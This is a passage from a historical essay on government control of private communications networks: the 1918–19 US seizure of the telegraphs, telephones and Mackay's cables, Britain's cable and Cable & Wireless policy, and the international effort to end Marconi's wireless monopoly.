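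After the war the government handed the lines it had built in the South to private companies. As Janson and Yoo (2013) recount in *The Wires Go to War*, an act of 1866 gave the government five years to buy every telegraph line at a price set by five arbitrators, but it let the option expire. By 1914 members of Congress had introduced more than seventy bills for a telegraph run by the Post Office, none of which became law.

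### A quarrel about a union

In spring 1918 Western Union was dismissing operators who joined the Commercial Telegraphers' Union, and the union was threatening to strike. A letter from the union's side, quoted in a University of Washington account, warned that union members had been watching for enemy agents on the wires, and that with those members out of work the spies would have "a free hand". The dispute went to the National War Labor Board, which President Wilson had created that April with representatives of employers and workers. The board proposed that Western Union let its employees join the union but not be required to recognize or bargain with it. Newcomb Carlton, the company's president, rejected the terms and said publicly that he would prefer a government takeover to giving in to unionization.

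Carlton's refusal was different in kind from Amodei's or Musk's. He wanted to choose the terms on which he employed people, and did not object to anything the army sent over his wires. The danger to the state came from a possible strike, which would have stopped military and private messages alike. The episode can therefore show whether a government can keep a network going through a labour dispute, but it is poor evidence of how a firm's staff would behave if they objected to the war work itself.

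Albert Burleson, the postmaster general, asked Congress for power over the lines in late June. He warned that spies might exploit private control and that a large part of the system faced "paralysis". He had long wanted the government to own the telegraphs and telephones, and had said so in his first annual report in 1913. One congressman told the House that everybody knew the postmaster general was a "bug" on government ownership. Carlton told a Senate committee that taking the telegraphs was unnecessary and that the case for taking the telephones was even weaker.

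Wilson's support decided the matter. He assured Congress that he would use the power only if the telegraphers struck, and the House approved the resolution by 222 votes to 4. He signed it on 16 July. It let him take over any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system "whenever he shall deem it necessary for the national security or defense", for the duration of the war and in return for just compensation. The union had called a strike for 8 July but withdrawn it at the request of the secretary of labor. On 22 July, with no strike under way, Wilson proclaimed that he was taking over every telegraph and telephone system in the country.

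Military need looks like a weak explanation for the telephone takeover, given its timing. Wilson put radio under the Navy's control the day the country entered the war in April 1917. He took the railways that December, when traffic to the Atlantic ports had brought them close to collapse. The telephones were in no such trouble, and he didn't take them until more than fifteen months into the war. The blog Purple Motes, in *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010), concludes that no specific wartime need clearly justified taking all of them. The Navy also already knew that it could use AT&T's network without a takeover. For three days in May 1916 it had run all communication between its bases and ships over that network, in a test that Janson and Yoo call successful.

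### The same managers under the Post Office

Burleson took control at midnight on 31 July 1918. The Hawera & Normanby Star's *America* (1918), a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper, gives the size of the system as about 22 million miles of telephone wire and 2.8 million miles of telegraph wire. The Post Office had nobody who could run such a system. In his first order after the takeover, Burleson told all officers and operators to keep doing their jobs and report to the same superiors as before.

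Burleson put a Wire Control Board in charge, made up of himself, two other postal officials and David Lewis, a former congressman who had long campaigned for public ownership. The board held operating authority for five months. In December Burleson transferred that authority to a new board made up entirely of industry executives: two from AT&T, one from Western Union and one representing the independent telephone companies.

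Theodore Vail, the president of AT&T, said he had felt more helpless going into his first meeting with Burleson than ever before in his life. But Burleson came to treat him as a confidential adviser, partly because both men believed that the country should have a single telephone system. In October the Post Office agreed to pay AT&T's usual dividend of eight dollars a share, cover its taxes, allow generously for depreciation and protect it against losses from the takeover, which left the government carrying the risk of the business.

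Burleson then used his authority to reduce competition. Before the war, AT&T had promised the Justice Department to stop buying its direct competitors. Burleson told rival local systems to plan mergers, and approved 34 of them. He also ordered the telegraph companies to operate as one system from 18 November, a week after the armistice ended the fighting, so that any office would accept any class of message. This probably helped customers, who previously had to find the right company's counter.

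Janson and Yoo give figures for what the year cost customers and the Treasury:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fee for a new telephone, from August 1918 | $5, $10 or $15, depending on the monthly rate |
| The same fee, from November 1918 | $3.50 |
| Long-distance calls, from January 1919 | Up 20%, worth about $10 million |
| Telegrams, by April 1919 | Up 20% |
| Telephone rate increases in total | About $50 million |
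| Increases that state courts blocked for a time | $16 million, in ten states |
| Treasury payments to cover losses | About $13 million, of which $9 million went to AT&T |

AT&T was entitled to $4 million more but gave it up to settle quickly. The Treasury's bill was small for an industry whose physical plant was worth more than $1.6 billion, but customers had expected lower prices from an owner that sought no profit. Burleson replied that other prices had doubled. Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president of AT&T, told Congress that the company's payroll had grown from $110 million in 1915 to $175 million in 1919, and that the price of copper had doubled by 1917. He told a congressman that practically "the whole story" of the government's loss was that it could not raise rates as fast as expenses rose.

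Kingsbury had a motive to say so, because AT&T wanted to keep the higher rates. He also testified that Burleson had not interfered in the company's operations. If that is right, we can learn little from the deficit about whether officials can manage a telephone network, because they hardly tried. Witnesses also gave reasons other than government management for the poorer service of those months. The vice president of the independents' association blamed a shortage of operators, and Burleson's deputy pointed out that the companies had released thousands of employees to the army.

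### The strikes that seizure did not prevent

Burleson was an odd choice to settle a dispute over union rights. The letter carriers' union, NALC, remembers him as one of the most anti-union postmasters general. He had told Congress in July that if the government took over the wires, their employees should belong to no "outside organization". In October he announced that the Post Office would treat union and non-union employees alike, but denied that it wanted anyone to join.

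In April 1919 telephone operators struck across much of New England. Burleson declared that the government could not allow its workers to strike, and warned Wilson that giving in would multiply the trouble. He calculated that extending the Boston operators' demands nationwide would cost the Bell companies nearly $40 million a year and the independents nearly $12 million. Telegraph operators walked out in June. By then the president of the Association of Western Union Employees, who described the company's treatment of its workers as fair, was telling Congress that the workers wanted private management back. Under the Post Office, they had lost extra pay for Sunday work.

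The takeover gave the operators no new reason to work, and it turned an ordinary wage demand into a challenge to the state. A government that seizes a firm to avert a strike must either offer the workers a settlement that the firm had refused or have a way to make them work. The July 1918 resolution provided for neither. Once Wilson controlled Western Union, he could have ordered it to accept the labour board's terms, but he gave control to a man who disliked those terms at least as much as Carlton did.

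### Clarence Mackay and the ocean cables

Most owners cooperated, but Clarence Mackay did not. He controlled the Commercial Cable Company, whose lines crossed the Atlantic, and the Postal Telegraph, Western Union's smaller rival on land. Wilson signed a proclamation taking over American-owned ocean cables on 2 November 1918, but Burleson did not take possession until mid-November, after the armistice. Critics concluded that he was taking the cables to complete a permanent public monopoly.

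Burleson argued that a recent breakdown on one cable system had shown that the government needed to be able to send traffic from any land line over whichever cables were working. In early December he ordered that Mackay's Atlantic cables and Western Union's come under one management. Mackay refused, and on 12 December Burleson took control of the cables from Mackay's company and gave it to Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union, who would run them for the government. Carlton's refusal of the labour board's terms had helped to bring on the whole takeover.

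Mackay's company kept resisting. In March 1919 Burleson removed its officers, directors and owners from any supervisory role and put in A. F. Adams, who represented the independent telephone companies on the operating board. This was the only time in either war that the government had to run a large company against its owner's will. It succeeded because other people had experience managing cables, and because the cables were already laid and could be used without Mackay's consent. But Mackay was resisting a merger, and the cable companies insisted in court that they had been giving the government service as fast and as secret as their lines allowed.

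### Judges decline to ask whether it was necessary

Mackay's Atlantic company and its Pacific sister sued to get the cables back. They argued that the resolution allowed a seizure only when national security required one, and that it plainly did not after 11 November. Learned Hand, then a federal trial judge in New York, dismissed both suits. Hand (1919) reasoned in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Same* that Congress had authorized the president to act "whenever he shall deem it necessary", so the only condition was that the president himself thought it necessary. Hand also reasoned that a commander-in-chief could not act quickly if he had to defend each decision before a judge, and might be unable to disclose some of his reasons.

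Hand thought the armistice made no difference to the president's power. It suspended the fighting, but only a treaty would end the war, and American troops were still in Germany and Russia. Wilson also had to negotiate the peace, and he might need fast, secret communication with almost any part of the world to do so. The owners could seek compensation in the Court of Claims, a federal court that heard money claims against the government.

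Hand wrote that a cable can only carry messages, so if the service was already as good as the companies alleged, the seizure served no public need. He acknowledged that the companies would then have had a case if judges could decide the question, but he held that they could not, even if the president had acted for purposes Congress never intended.

While the companies' appeal was pending, the government returned the cables and the money they had earned. On 9 June 1919 the Supreme Court, in White's opinion in *Commercial Cable Company v. Burleson*, declared the dispute moot and ordered the lower court to set Hand's decrees aside. A later court still cited Hand's reasoning, in *United States v. Western Union*, to support the view that Congress can empower the president to seize cables in wartime.

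A week earlier the justices had decided a larger case on the merits. South Dakota had sued in January to stop telephone companies from charging Burleson's local rates, which were higher than the state allowed. AT&T's general counsel, who also headed the legal department of Burleson's operating board, worked with the Post Office's solicitor to get a test case to Washington quickly. The state relied on a clause in the resolution that preserved the states' "lawful police regulations". In American law "police power" can cover almost everything a state regulates or only health, safety and morals.

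In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. South Dakota* (1919), Chief Justice Edward White chose the narrow meaning. He wrote that a state may limit telephone charges because a company owes its customers a reasonable price. But once the United States was operating the lines and collecting the revenue, he reasoned, a state that limited charges would be regulating the federal government. The states' lawyers had also attacked the president's motives and denied that any emergency existed. White answered that these complaints alleged an abuse of discretion, which courts had no authority to correct. Only Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, and he gave no reasons.

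These opinions show that a clearly worded statute can give a government broad power in wartime. They don't settle the question Judge Lin faced in 2026, because neither Mackay nor South Dakota claimed that the federal government was punishing anyone for speaking. The laws Hegseth used also required written findings, while the 1918 resolution required only the president's judgment.

### Why Congress gave the wires back

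Burleson's victory in *Dakota Central* hurt him, because state regulators had lost control of local rates and now wanted the companies returned as soon as possible. AT&T and the independents, which had asked in May for their property back, wanted the same, as did the telegraph workers. Burleson had lost the support of unions and customers. The official who ran the railways, by contrast, had raised wages and encouraged collective bargaining, and railway workers wanted federal control to continue.

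He did try to keep the lines. In a draft statement of November 1918, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, he valued the Bell system's plant at about $1.2 billion and the other telephone companies' at up to $400 million. He thought the public objected mainly to the cost of buying them, and suggested that the government could keep paying the owners annual compensation instead. In December the chairman of the House postal committee proposed that Burleson negotiate purchases, but by late January a majority of that committee wanted the lines returned by the end of 1919.

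Besides the purchase price, a government buying the telephone system would have to pay for new telephones. According to Kingsbury, each one needed about $150 of investment, and AT&T had installed 168,000 in the first three months of 1919. That comes to about $25 million for the quarter, nearly twice what the Treasury paid to cover the whole year's losses. A private company could raise such money by selling shares to investors willing to take a risk, but a government would have to borrow it, tax for it or charge more for calls, when callers were already angry.

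Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation of a network works best when the technology is stable, the risks are clear, little new investment is needed and the supporters of public control have realistic expectations. Kingsbury's figures strongly support the point about investment. I would put less weight on the year as a test of public management, given who was managing. John and Laborie add a cause from outside the Post Office, arguing that the Army Signal Corps's wartime telephone project improved the reputation of public-spirited private management and so helped to discredit government ownership.

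The resolution had got through Congress on the promise that government control would be temporary. The sponsor had disowned any plan for permanent ownership, and the text ended control when peace was proclaimed. Burleson would have needed a new law to keep the wires after that, and Congress had just heard from almost everyone who disliked the existing one. The sponsor himself apologized for the resolution if government control meant higher rates.

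Wilson signed the repeal on 11 July 1919, and the telegraphs and telephones went back to their owners at midnight on 31 July. The repeal let Burleson's rates continue for up to four months. AT&T also kept the charge for new connections that Burleson had introduced as a wartime measure to save labour and materials. The company had wanted such a charge since before the war.

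## Can a state rely on cables it does not own? Britain and its rivals, 1870–1947

Britain bought its inland telegraphs permanently in 1870, half a century before Congress decided against doing the same. Shareholders profited from the sale, and many invested the proceeds in submarine cables, which the government left in private hands. John Pender, a textile merchant, gained the most. His companies' cables reached India in 1870 and Hong Kong and Australia within the next two years. In 1872 he merged several of the companies into the Eastern Telegraph Company. With its affiliates, Eastern ran the largest cable network in the world, and it often carried British orders to distant fleets and colonies.

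Newspapers and chambers of commerce had complained about the inland telegraph companies' prices and patchy service, which a public monopoly might improve. Ocean cables were riskier. The Treasury had guaranteed investors a return on a Red Sea cable that failed in 1860, and it kept paying them for decades. After that failure, ministers preferred to leave the risk to private investors and look for cheaper ways to secure service in wartime.

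### Control without buying

The Admiralty helped the companies by measuring sea depths along likely routes. The Treasury subsidized some lines that ordinary traffic would not support. It agreed to pay for one to South Africa in 1879, after news of the British defeat at Isandlwana in the Zulu War had taken about three weeks to reach London. In return, the government could insist on British staff and a route that touched only British territory.

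A company also needed permission to bring a cable ashore. The Colonial Office's *CO129-147*, a file of letters from 1870, contains the terms for landing one at Singapore. Government messages would go first, and the government could take possession of the cable in an emergency. A brief in the Public Record Office, written around 1900 for the government's senior legal advisers, the Law Officers, gathers later examples.

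| Source of the power | What the government could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph Act 1863, extended in 1866 to all incorporated telegraph companies | Take possession of the works, or only control the messages | Each warrant lasts a week but is renewable; the Treasury pays for lost profit |
| South African contract, 1879 | Take possession for as long as it thinks necessary; the companies must do all in their power to help | Compensation, by arbitration if necessary |
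| Turks and Caicos ordinance, 1891 | As in 1863, on the local commissioner's warrant | The commissioner must report the reasons to the governor of Jamaica |
| Jamaica law, 1898 | Take possession and work the line with government staff | No compensation for extra wartime business the company might have won |

These clauses imposed almost no burden until a war came. The 1879 contract also obliged the companies to help staff a seized station.

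The arrangement had gaps, however. The Law Officers had advised in 1898 that the government had "no general power" over private telegraph companies, so its powers depended on the wording of each law, licence or contract. Some companies had no licence, a problem the Law Officers' *Legal Position of Cable Companies who had Landed Cables in Certain Colonies* (1903) addressed. Officials also usually took "emergency" to mean a war or disturbance that directly affected the British Empire, so it was unclear what a governor could do in other wars.

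In May 1898, soon after the United States and Spain went to war, the governor of Barbados blocked American military intelligence without owning the cable. When a Spanish warship put into Bridgetown, he used a local law to start censoring telegrams through the cable company's clerk. The American consul handed in a coded message to Washington. The governor had it interpreted, found that it reported the arrival of a Spanish troopship, and stopped it. According to a brief in the Public Record Office, the Law Officers later said he should not have started censoring merely because a warship had come in.

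Historians disagree about how far strategy shaped this network. Paul Kennedy and Daniel Headrick, who wrote a history of telecommunications titled *The Invisible Weapon*, give it a large role. Winseck and Pike (2008), in *Communication and empire*, argue that such accounts project the rivalries of the First World War onto earlier decades. They stress that governments owned less than 20% of the world's cables even in 1910, and that companies of several nationalities divided up markets and fixed prices together. In their account, many regions under formal imperial rule had some of the worst connections anywhere, which is hard to explain if military planners chose the routes.

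They explain persuasively why companies laid cables where they did. But the emergency clauses show that British officials had war in mind from at least 1863. A government can let merchants choose the routes and still arrange to control the stations when fighting starts.

### Who refused whom at Manila

George Dewey's American squadron destroyed the Spanish fleet in Manila Bay on 1 May 1898, but Dewey had no quick way to tell Washington. The cable he needed ran from Manila to Hong Kong and belonged to Eastern Extension, one of Eastern's affiliates. Dewey recalls in *The Battle of Manila Bay*, a chapter of his autobiography, that he offered to share the cable with the Spanish captain-general if the Americans could send messages to Hong Kong. A naval editor's note to the telegram Dewey wrote that day gives a harsher version, in which he threatened to cut the cable if the Spanish refused. The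 captain-general did refuse, and on 2 May Dewey had the supply ship *Zafiro* cut the cable.

Dewey may not have minded losing the cable. A former officer of the cruiser *Baltimore*, in a memoir published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1950), recalled that the ship's captain had found two marines aboard who could operate a cable. The captain wanted to pick up the seaward end and set up an American station, but Dewey refused, reportedly because he did not want the Navy Department "asking him conundrums". This account is second-hand and was printed half a century later. The plan might have failed anyway, since the company's staff in Hong Kong would have had to answer the station's signals.

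William Day, the secretary of state, next asked whether the company's British owners would confidentially let American officials use the line. In *Mr. Hay to Mr. Day*, John Hay, the American ambassador in London, reported the answer of the company's chairman, the Marquis of Tweeddale. Spain had formally forbidden the company to carry American messages and had refused Tweeddale's offer to carry both sides' telegrams. If he defied the Spanish government, his shareholders could lose the concession that allowed the company to operate in the Philippines, so he would do it only if the United States formally guaranteed the company against every resulting loss.

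Tweeddale was protecting a valuable concession. According to an 1899 paper in the National Library of New Zealand, the company had promised Spain a better service, with the cable running directly into Manila, and in return Spain had extended the company's exclusive right to the Hong Kong route by twenty years. The company wanted to keep out a possible American cable across the Pacific. By 1899, according to the same paper, the war with the United States had probably made these rights worthless.

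Washington also needed permission from Britain, which was neutral, to land a cable at Hong Kong. *Mr. Day to Mr. Hay* repeats the ambassador's warning that the Law Officers were considering the Manila cable and would probably say no, because concessions would violate neutrality. On 1 June Hay telegraphed that Britain would not allow the landing.

Spain refused in order to deny its enemy a weapon, Britain to protect its neutrality, and the company to protect its investment. The company's refusal was the weakest, because Tweeddale named the terms on which he would give way. The United States evidently never met them, since the cable was still broken on 17 August, after the fighting had stopped, when Hay passed on the company's question whether Washington had any objection "now" to a repair.

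British neutrality did less harm to Dewey than the refusals suggest. He sent dispatches by ship to Hong Kong and had them telegraphed from there, so a reply from Washington took about six days. The colonial authorities once objected that sending military messages breached neutrality, but they settled the matter by letting the American lieutenant in charge of the *Zafiro* censor his own side's telegrams. Dewey had a slow substitute for the company's cable, and he was not losing a battle while he waited for replies.

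### What one end of a cable can control

Spain depended on foreign cables far more than the United States did. Before the Manila cable was cut, Spanish commanders there reached Madrid through Hong Kong. Spain's general in Cuba used lines through Jamaica and Bermuda, both British. The United States did not protest, but it tried to cut the cables that landed in Cuba.

Cables were hard to find and cut. In *Silencing the Enemy*, published by War on the Rocks, the historian Jonathan Winkler describes one attempt. On 11 May, small boats went close inshore at Cienfuegos, on Cuba's southern coast, to look for the cables. Lifting the first one took thirty men, and sawing through it took more than half an hour. The crews later came under heavy rifle fire. The auxiliary cruiser *St. Louis* and another ship searched fourteen times for the cables between Santiago and Cienfuegos and never found them.

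The US government could control the cables that landed in New York more easily. On 25 April the president ordered the army's chief signal officer, Adolphus Greely, to take control of all seven systems there. According to the brief in the Public Record Office, the companies' presidents signed agreements to follow Greely's directions, and assistants in each office swore to obey a military censor. Troops did not have to occupy the offices, and commercial traffic continued, but the government could read, stop or speed up any message.

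Greely went further on 12 May and told the transatlantic companies not to carry messages useful to Spain. The two American companies, Western Union and Commercial Cable, stopped carrying Spanish government telegrams across the Atlantic. The British and French companies decided that the order applied only to their lines on American soil. They kept carrying Spanish messages between British or French stations, including some through Nova Scotia and Bermuda, and took on the traffic the American companies had turned away. The Public Record Office brief records that the United States accepted this and did not try to coerce them.

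Greely could control the New York stations and the American firms, but the foreign owners routed messages around both. Britain's licences worked better than American orders partly because so many of the other landing places were also British.

The foreign owners could also serve both sides at once. One French company worked with a Spanish censor in its Santiago office and an American censor at the end of its line near Guantánamo. After American forces captured the territory, they let the company repair a cable they had cut, then used it to link their army with Washington.

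British officials concluded in their brief that a country with worldwide commerce and a powerful navy, like Britain, gained most from keeping neutral cables open. Britain had not protested when Dewey cut a British company's cable, and the American attorney general reportedly refused to compensate the company. Winkler thinks Britain accepted the precedent because it wanted the same right.

### Subsidies that did not buy control

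France, Germany, Spain and Portugal had all been subsidising Eastern's affiliates to connect their African colonies. Winseck and Pike see this as evidence that the imperial powers often cooperated. The arrangement also left those powers subject to British censorship when Britain went to war with the Boer republics in 1899. British officials stopped coded telegrams for the whole of East and South Africa at Aden, a British port where the cables met.

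Several governments now wanted lines of their own. Captain George Squier of the US Army Signal Corps, whose 1900 lecture features in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Telegraphy and Cable Cutting*, thought coal and cables had largely won the war with Spain. He urged a network linking Washington with its new overseas possessions. In 1903, the Commercial Pacific Cable Company's line from San Francisco reached Manila. The company appeared to be American, but Eastern secretly owned half of it, and Eastern's Danish partner owned another quarter.

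In 1902 Britain added a publicly owned cable, which ran from Canada to Australia and New Zealand by way of Fanning Island, Fiji and Norfolk Island. Britain, Canada, New Zealand and three Australian colonies had agreed to share the cost. The route gave Australia a connection that avoided both foreign soil and the Mediterranean, where an enemy could easily cut the older lines.

Defence was only part of the reason for building the Pacific cable. Sandford Fleming, the Canadian engineer who campaigned for it, complained above all about the private companies' high prices and hoped that cheap messages would hold the empire together. Eastern fought the plan and offered its own all-British route via South Africa, which it finished in 1901. The governments could have accepted that offer and saved their money if they had wanted only a safe second line to Australia, but they also wanted a competitor.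 Winseck and Pike call the Pacific cable the only real exception to Britain's policy of not competing with private cable companies abroad.

### August 1914

Germany had also laid its own cables. Early on 5 August 1914, within hours of Britain's declaration of war, the Post Office cable ship *Alert* began hauling them up in the English Channel. It cut five, which ran from Emden, Germany, to France, Spain, Tenerife and, by way of the Azores, New York. Germany had avoided dependence on British firms, but its cables still had to pass British waters, and its navy could not protect them there.

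Germany then had to rely on radio, which its enemies could hear, and on the goodwill of neutrals. For a time the United States let German diplomats send coded messages over its own diplomatic cable. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, used that route to propose an alliance with Mexico against the United States. The cable ran through Britain, and British codebreakers read the telegram. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

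British censors also delayed or stopped neutral merchants' business messages on cables that passed through British offices, and American firms complained loudly. The United States could hardly retaliate against the cables without harming its own trade.

Britain's network survived with little damage. A committee had calculated in 1911 that an enemy would need to cut 49 cables to isolate Britain, 15 to isolate Canada and 5 to isolate South Africa. German cruisers raided the publicly owned station at Fanning Island in September 1914 and a private one in the Cocos Islands that November. The Cocos staff radioed a warning before the landing party reached them, and an Australian cruiser then destroyed the raider, the *Emden*. Both stations were working again before the end of the year. The Museum of the History of Science in Oxford attributes the network's nearly unbroken service to its spare routes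 and British naval superiority, neither of which depended on whether the state owned the cables.

This model may not work for other states. British companies had their headquarters in London and their main stations in British territory, and the Royal Navy protected their trade. They had no reason to refuse the British government in a major war, and the government could take their property if they did. The Spanish and German cases are much more relevant to client states.

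### From private network to public company

Short-wave radio ended the old arrangement. In 1926 and 1927 the Post Office opened radio services to Canada, Australia, South Africa and India, using stations that Marconi's company had built. The radio services were much cheaper than cables and quickly took traffic from them, including from the governments' own Pacific line. Ministers feared that the cable companies might close down and distribute their large reserves to shareholders before competition used up the money.

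Britain and the Dominions, its self-governing partners such as Canada and Australia, met in 1928 to decide what to do about the cables. The armed forces wanted to keep them because radio messages were easier to intercept. The conference therefore recommended merging the cable and wireless businesses so that profits from one could support the other.

The new company, Imperial and International Communications, began work in 1929 and became Cable & Wireless in 1934. It took over the Pacific cable and rented the Post Office's radio stations for £250,000 a year. The governments could supervise its rates through an advisory committee and take control of the company in war. Half of any profit above a standard £1,865,000 a year was to go towards customer benefits, such as lower prices, but the Depression kept profits well below that level.

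Military need and falling profit both shaped the merger. Lost traffic forced the governments to make a decision in 1928, and they preserved the cables rather than let radio replace them because they wanted secret communications. But they did not think that defence required public ownership, since they handed the Pacific cable to a private company.

Military need is a much weaker explanation for the government's takeover of Cable & Wireless in 1947. The company had worked closely with the government throughout the Second World War, and the government already had the right to control it in an emergency, so taking its shares would give commanders little they did not have. The company was not about to fail either, because the war had greatly increased its traffic, though peace and competition from American radio companies made its future less secure.

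The Dominions pushed hardest for change. Australia and New Zealand disliked depending on a London company for communications they considered a national responsibility. During the war they had also wanted direct radio links with the United States, which took business away from the company's routes. At a 1945 conference in London, the Commonwealth governments recommended that each country take its own overseas telegraph services into public ownership and that a joint board coordinate them.

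Britain's new Labour government was willing to nationalize Cable & Wireless because it favoured public ownership and was already planning to nationalize much larger industries. Parliament passed the Cable and Wireless Act in 1946, and the state took over all the company's shares on 1 January 1947. Commonwealth politics and Labour's programme seem to explain the timing better than any failure by the company to serve the armed forces. Cable & Wireless kept its name and continued to run most of its overseas stations. In 1950 the Post Office took over the company's stations in Britain, eighty years after it had taken over the inland telegraphs.

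## How did states end Marconi's control over wireless? 1899–1919

Marconi's company tried to decide who could use wireless a quarter of a century before its short-wave stations took the cable companies' traffic. In September 1899 the US naval attaché in London asked the price of sets for two cruisers. The company refused to sell just two, but offered to equip at least twenty ships for a royalty of £2,000 a year. Howeth (1963) prints the reply in *Negotiations With the British Marconi Company*. Howeth, a retired captain, wrote the US Navy's official history of its radio service and plainly disliked the Marconi companies, so the book's figures are more trustworthy than its judgments.

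### Sets for hire, with an operator

Marconi's company leased wireless sets to merchant ships and supplied the operators. Its standing orders required operators on ships and on shore to refuse messages from stations using another maker's equipment, except in an emergency. Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Patent Situation*, treats these rules as a substitute for suing over patents. In 1899 no court had yet tested Marconi's American patent, and a lawsuit could take years, while operators could refuse a rival's messages immediately.

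The refusal was effective because of geography. A German shipping line could buy German sets, but its ships still had to reach a station on the English coast. In 1901 the company also signed up Lloyd's, the London insurance market, whose coastal stations reported ship movements. Lloyd's agreed to use only Marconi equipment and to ignore calls from other systems. No foreign government could replace those stations, because none controlled the land they stood on.

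This in effect gave Marconi a veto over messages to and from a foreign state's merchant ships near Britain. It affected naval operations much less. The terms Marconi later offered the US Navy allowed messages to and from any warship, and with anyone during a war or emergency. The British and Italian governments, however, had signed contracts that stopped them from exchanging messages with rival sets.

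The company gave both a technical and a commercial reason for refusing to communicate with rival sets. When American officials asked that a lightship station using Marconi sets accept messages from German ones, the company's general manager replied that this was practically impossible. But in October 1899, during yacht races off New York, a Marconi set on a cable ship had exchanged messages for an hour with a rival inventor's set on a steamer. Interference between stations was a real problem, though refusing to answer rivals did not prevent it. In the US Navy's tests of three Marconi sets that autumn, every message became unreadable when the third set transmitted.

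The commercial argument against making Marconi stations answer every set was better. Stephen Gwynn, an Irish MP, told the Commons that the company had a capital of £750,000 and had spent much of it building its network (Hansard, 1907). A Marconi set was worth hiring because so many stations would answer it. If those stations had to answer all sets, a shipowner could buy the cheapest one and still use the network. Gwynn wanted the government to license rival stations and let them compete, but he said the Post Office had granted no licences since 1903.

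### A duty to answer: Berlin, 1903 and 1906

Germany hosted eight other countries at a conference in Berlin in August 1903. The German chairman, Sydow, complained that Lloyd's stations did not reply to ships using systems other than Marconi's. He proposed that coastal stations accept messages from any ship. The minutes, published in English as *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy*, record who resisted his proposal.

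Luigi Solari, an Italian naval lieutenant who had taken part in Marconi's long-distance trials, said that different systems did not work together reliably. He also objected to making the owners of expensive stations serve ships with cheap sets. J. C. Lamb of the British Post Office thought companies might reasonably hesitate to open their stations to every competitor without compensation. Lamb added that British law let companies set up stations without accepting any conditions, so his government would need new powers to make them open their stations to competitors. Parliament granted those powers in 1904.

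Germany had a strategic motive as well. Britain already dominated the seas and the cables, and a British radio monopoly on top of that looked like a military threat, according to a modern introduction to Waterbury (1903), *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy*, an article by one of the American delegates. Seven delegations, all but Britain's and Italy's, agreed to recommend common rules to their governments, according to the protocol that Howeth (1963) reprints in *Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903*.

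A larger conference met in Berlin in October 1906 and produced a treaty. Tower (1906), in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*, reported the negotiations to Washington and enclosed the treaty's text. Article 3 obliged coastal stations and ships to exchange messages "without distinction of the radio-telegraphic system". Governments promised to impose this duty on the private companies they licensed. Each coastal station would keep a charge for every message it handled, which answered part of Lamb's complaint. Marconi's company would earn money from its rivals' traffic, but it could no longer win leases by refusing to handle that traffic.

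The British and Italian contracts with Marconi nearly prevented the treaty. As a compromise, a government could exempt particular stations if it opened others to serve the same area, and seventeen governments declared they would not use this exemption. The Americans also proposed requiring ships to answer one another. The chief British delegate told them his delegation would fight them "tooth and nail". The conference approved the proposal almost unanimously, but put it in a separate agreement so that Britain and Italy could sign the main treaty without accepting it.

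Critics in the Commons feared that foreign ships would now remove their Marconi sets, weakening a network that the Admiralty considered valuable in an emergency. The Admiralty still wanted Britain to ratify the treaty, which took away little of its military freedom. Naval stations could still choose which stations they communicated with, as long as they answered distress calls and avoided interfering with other stations.

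The treaty took effect in July 1908, five years after the first conference. The United States had pushed hardest for the duty, but the Senate failed to ratify the treaty that year, when commercial and amateur radio interests opposed regulation (Howeth, 1963, *Achievement of Federal Regulation*). It reconsidered only after the country lost its invitation to the next conference, and ratified in 1912. In April of that year the *Carpathia*, which had picked up the *Titanic*'s survivors, reportedly still refused information to the *Birma*, which had offered help but did not use a Marconi set. That summer, the London conference extended the duty to messages between ships.

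### Britain buys the coast stations

Sydney Buxton, the postmaster general, announced on 30 September 1909 that the Post Office was buying all of Marconi's British stations for communication with ships. Hansard (1909) gives the price as £15,000, which covered land, buildings, equipment and the free use of Marconi's present and future patents for fourteen years, mainly for communicating with ships and islands. Lloyd's gave up its stations for the value of their equipment and cancelled its 1901 agreement with Marconi.

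The Spectator (1909) named six stations that passed from Marconi to the Post Office (Liverpool, the Lizard, Crookhaven, Rosslare, Caister and Niton) and a seventh that Marconi had run jointly with Lloyd's. In another answer in Hansard (1909), Buxton said the Post Office had recently built its own station at Bolt Head for about £2,000. Six new stations at that price would have cost £12,000, so the Post Office paid almost nothing extra for the patents. The treaty probably helped to keep the price down, because once the stations had to answer every ship, Marconi could no longer use them to exclude its rivals.

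Buxton said that public ownership served both commerce and strategy, and that the Admiralty wanted the Post Office to control the stations. He also promised to employ Marconi's and Lloyd's operators, which dealt with the staffing problem that can ruin a takeover. The company kept Poldhu and Clifden, its long-distance stations for American traffic. When an MP asked whether the government could take those two in a war, Buxton said "I think that is so" but asked for notice of the question. In 1914 the government commandeered Poldhu and two other high-power stations, at Towyn and Carnarvon, according to a press report reproduced in InfoAge's *Marconi Eras*.

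### The US Navy buys elsewhere

Britain could buy the stations on its own coast from Marconi's company, which was subject to British law. The US Navy was a foreign customer, and it avoided Marconi's control by choosing not to depend on the company.

The Navy's tests of 1899 went well apart from the interference. Two warships exchanged messages at up to 36.5 miles, and on 1 December the responsible bureau chief, Rear Admiral Bradford, recommended adopting the system. He changed his mind within days. The company wanted $10,000 down and $10,000 a year for twenty sets, which Bradford's budget did not allow, and it still refused to sell them outright. The Navy then waited two years for something better, according to *The Unhurried Search for Radio Equipment* (Howeth, 1963). In 1903 it ordered twenty sets from Germany.

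By 1904 that purchase had made the Navy dependent on Germany for spare parts. Relations with Germany were uncertain, so the Navy invited American makers to compete, but their sets were not always good. Howeth (1963), in *Early Expansion of Naval Radio Communications*, describes one American firm that guaranteed its sets to 250 miles, though the maximum reception distance on the battleship *Alabama* was 70 miles.

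Marconi's American subsidiary declined to join the 1904 trials without a promise of payment if it succeeded. It offered the Navy a contract for $50,000 a year, plus the market price of the sets. The contract would have required the Navy to use its powers to stop other systems from interfering with Marconi's stations. It would also have barred the Navy from using its own Marconi sets to exchange signals with merchant ships that carried a rival's equipment, except in wars and emergencies. These terms would have made the Navy's coastal stations part of Marconi's private network. The bureau called the offer an "audacious attempt" to draw the government into a monopoly.

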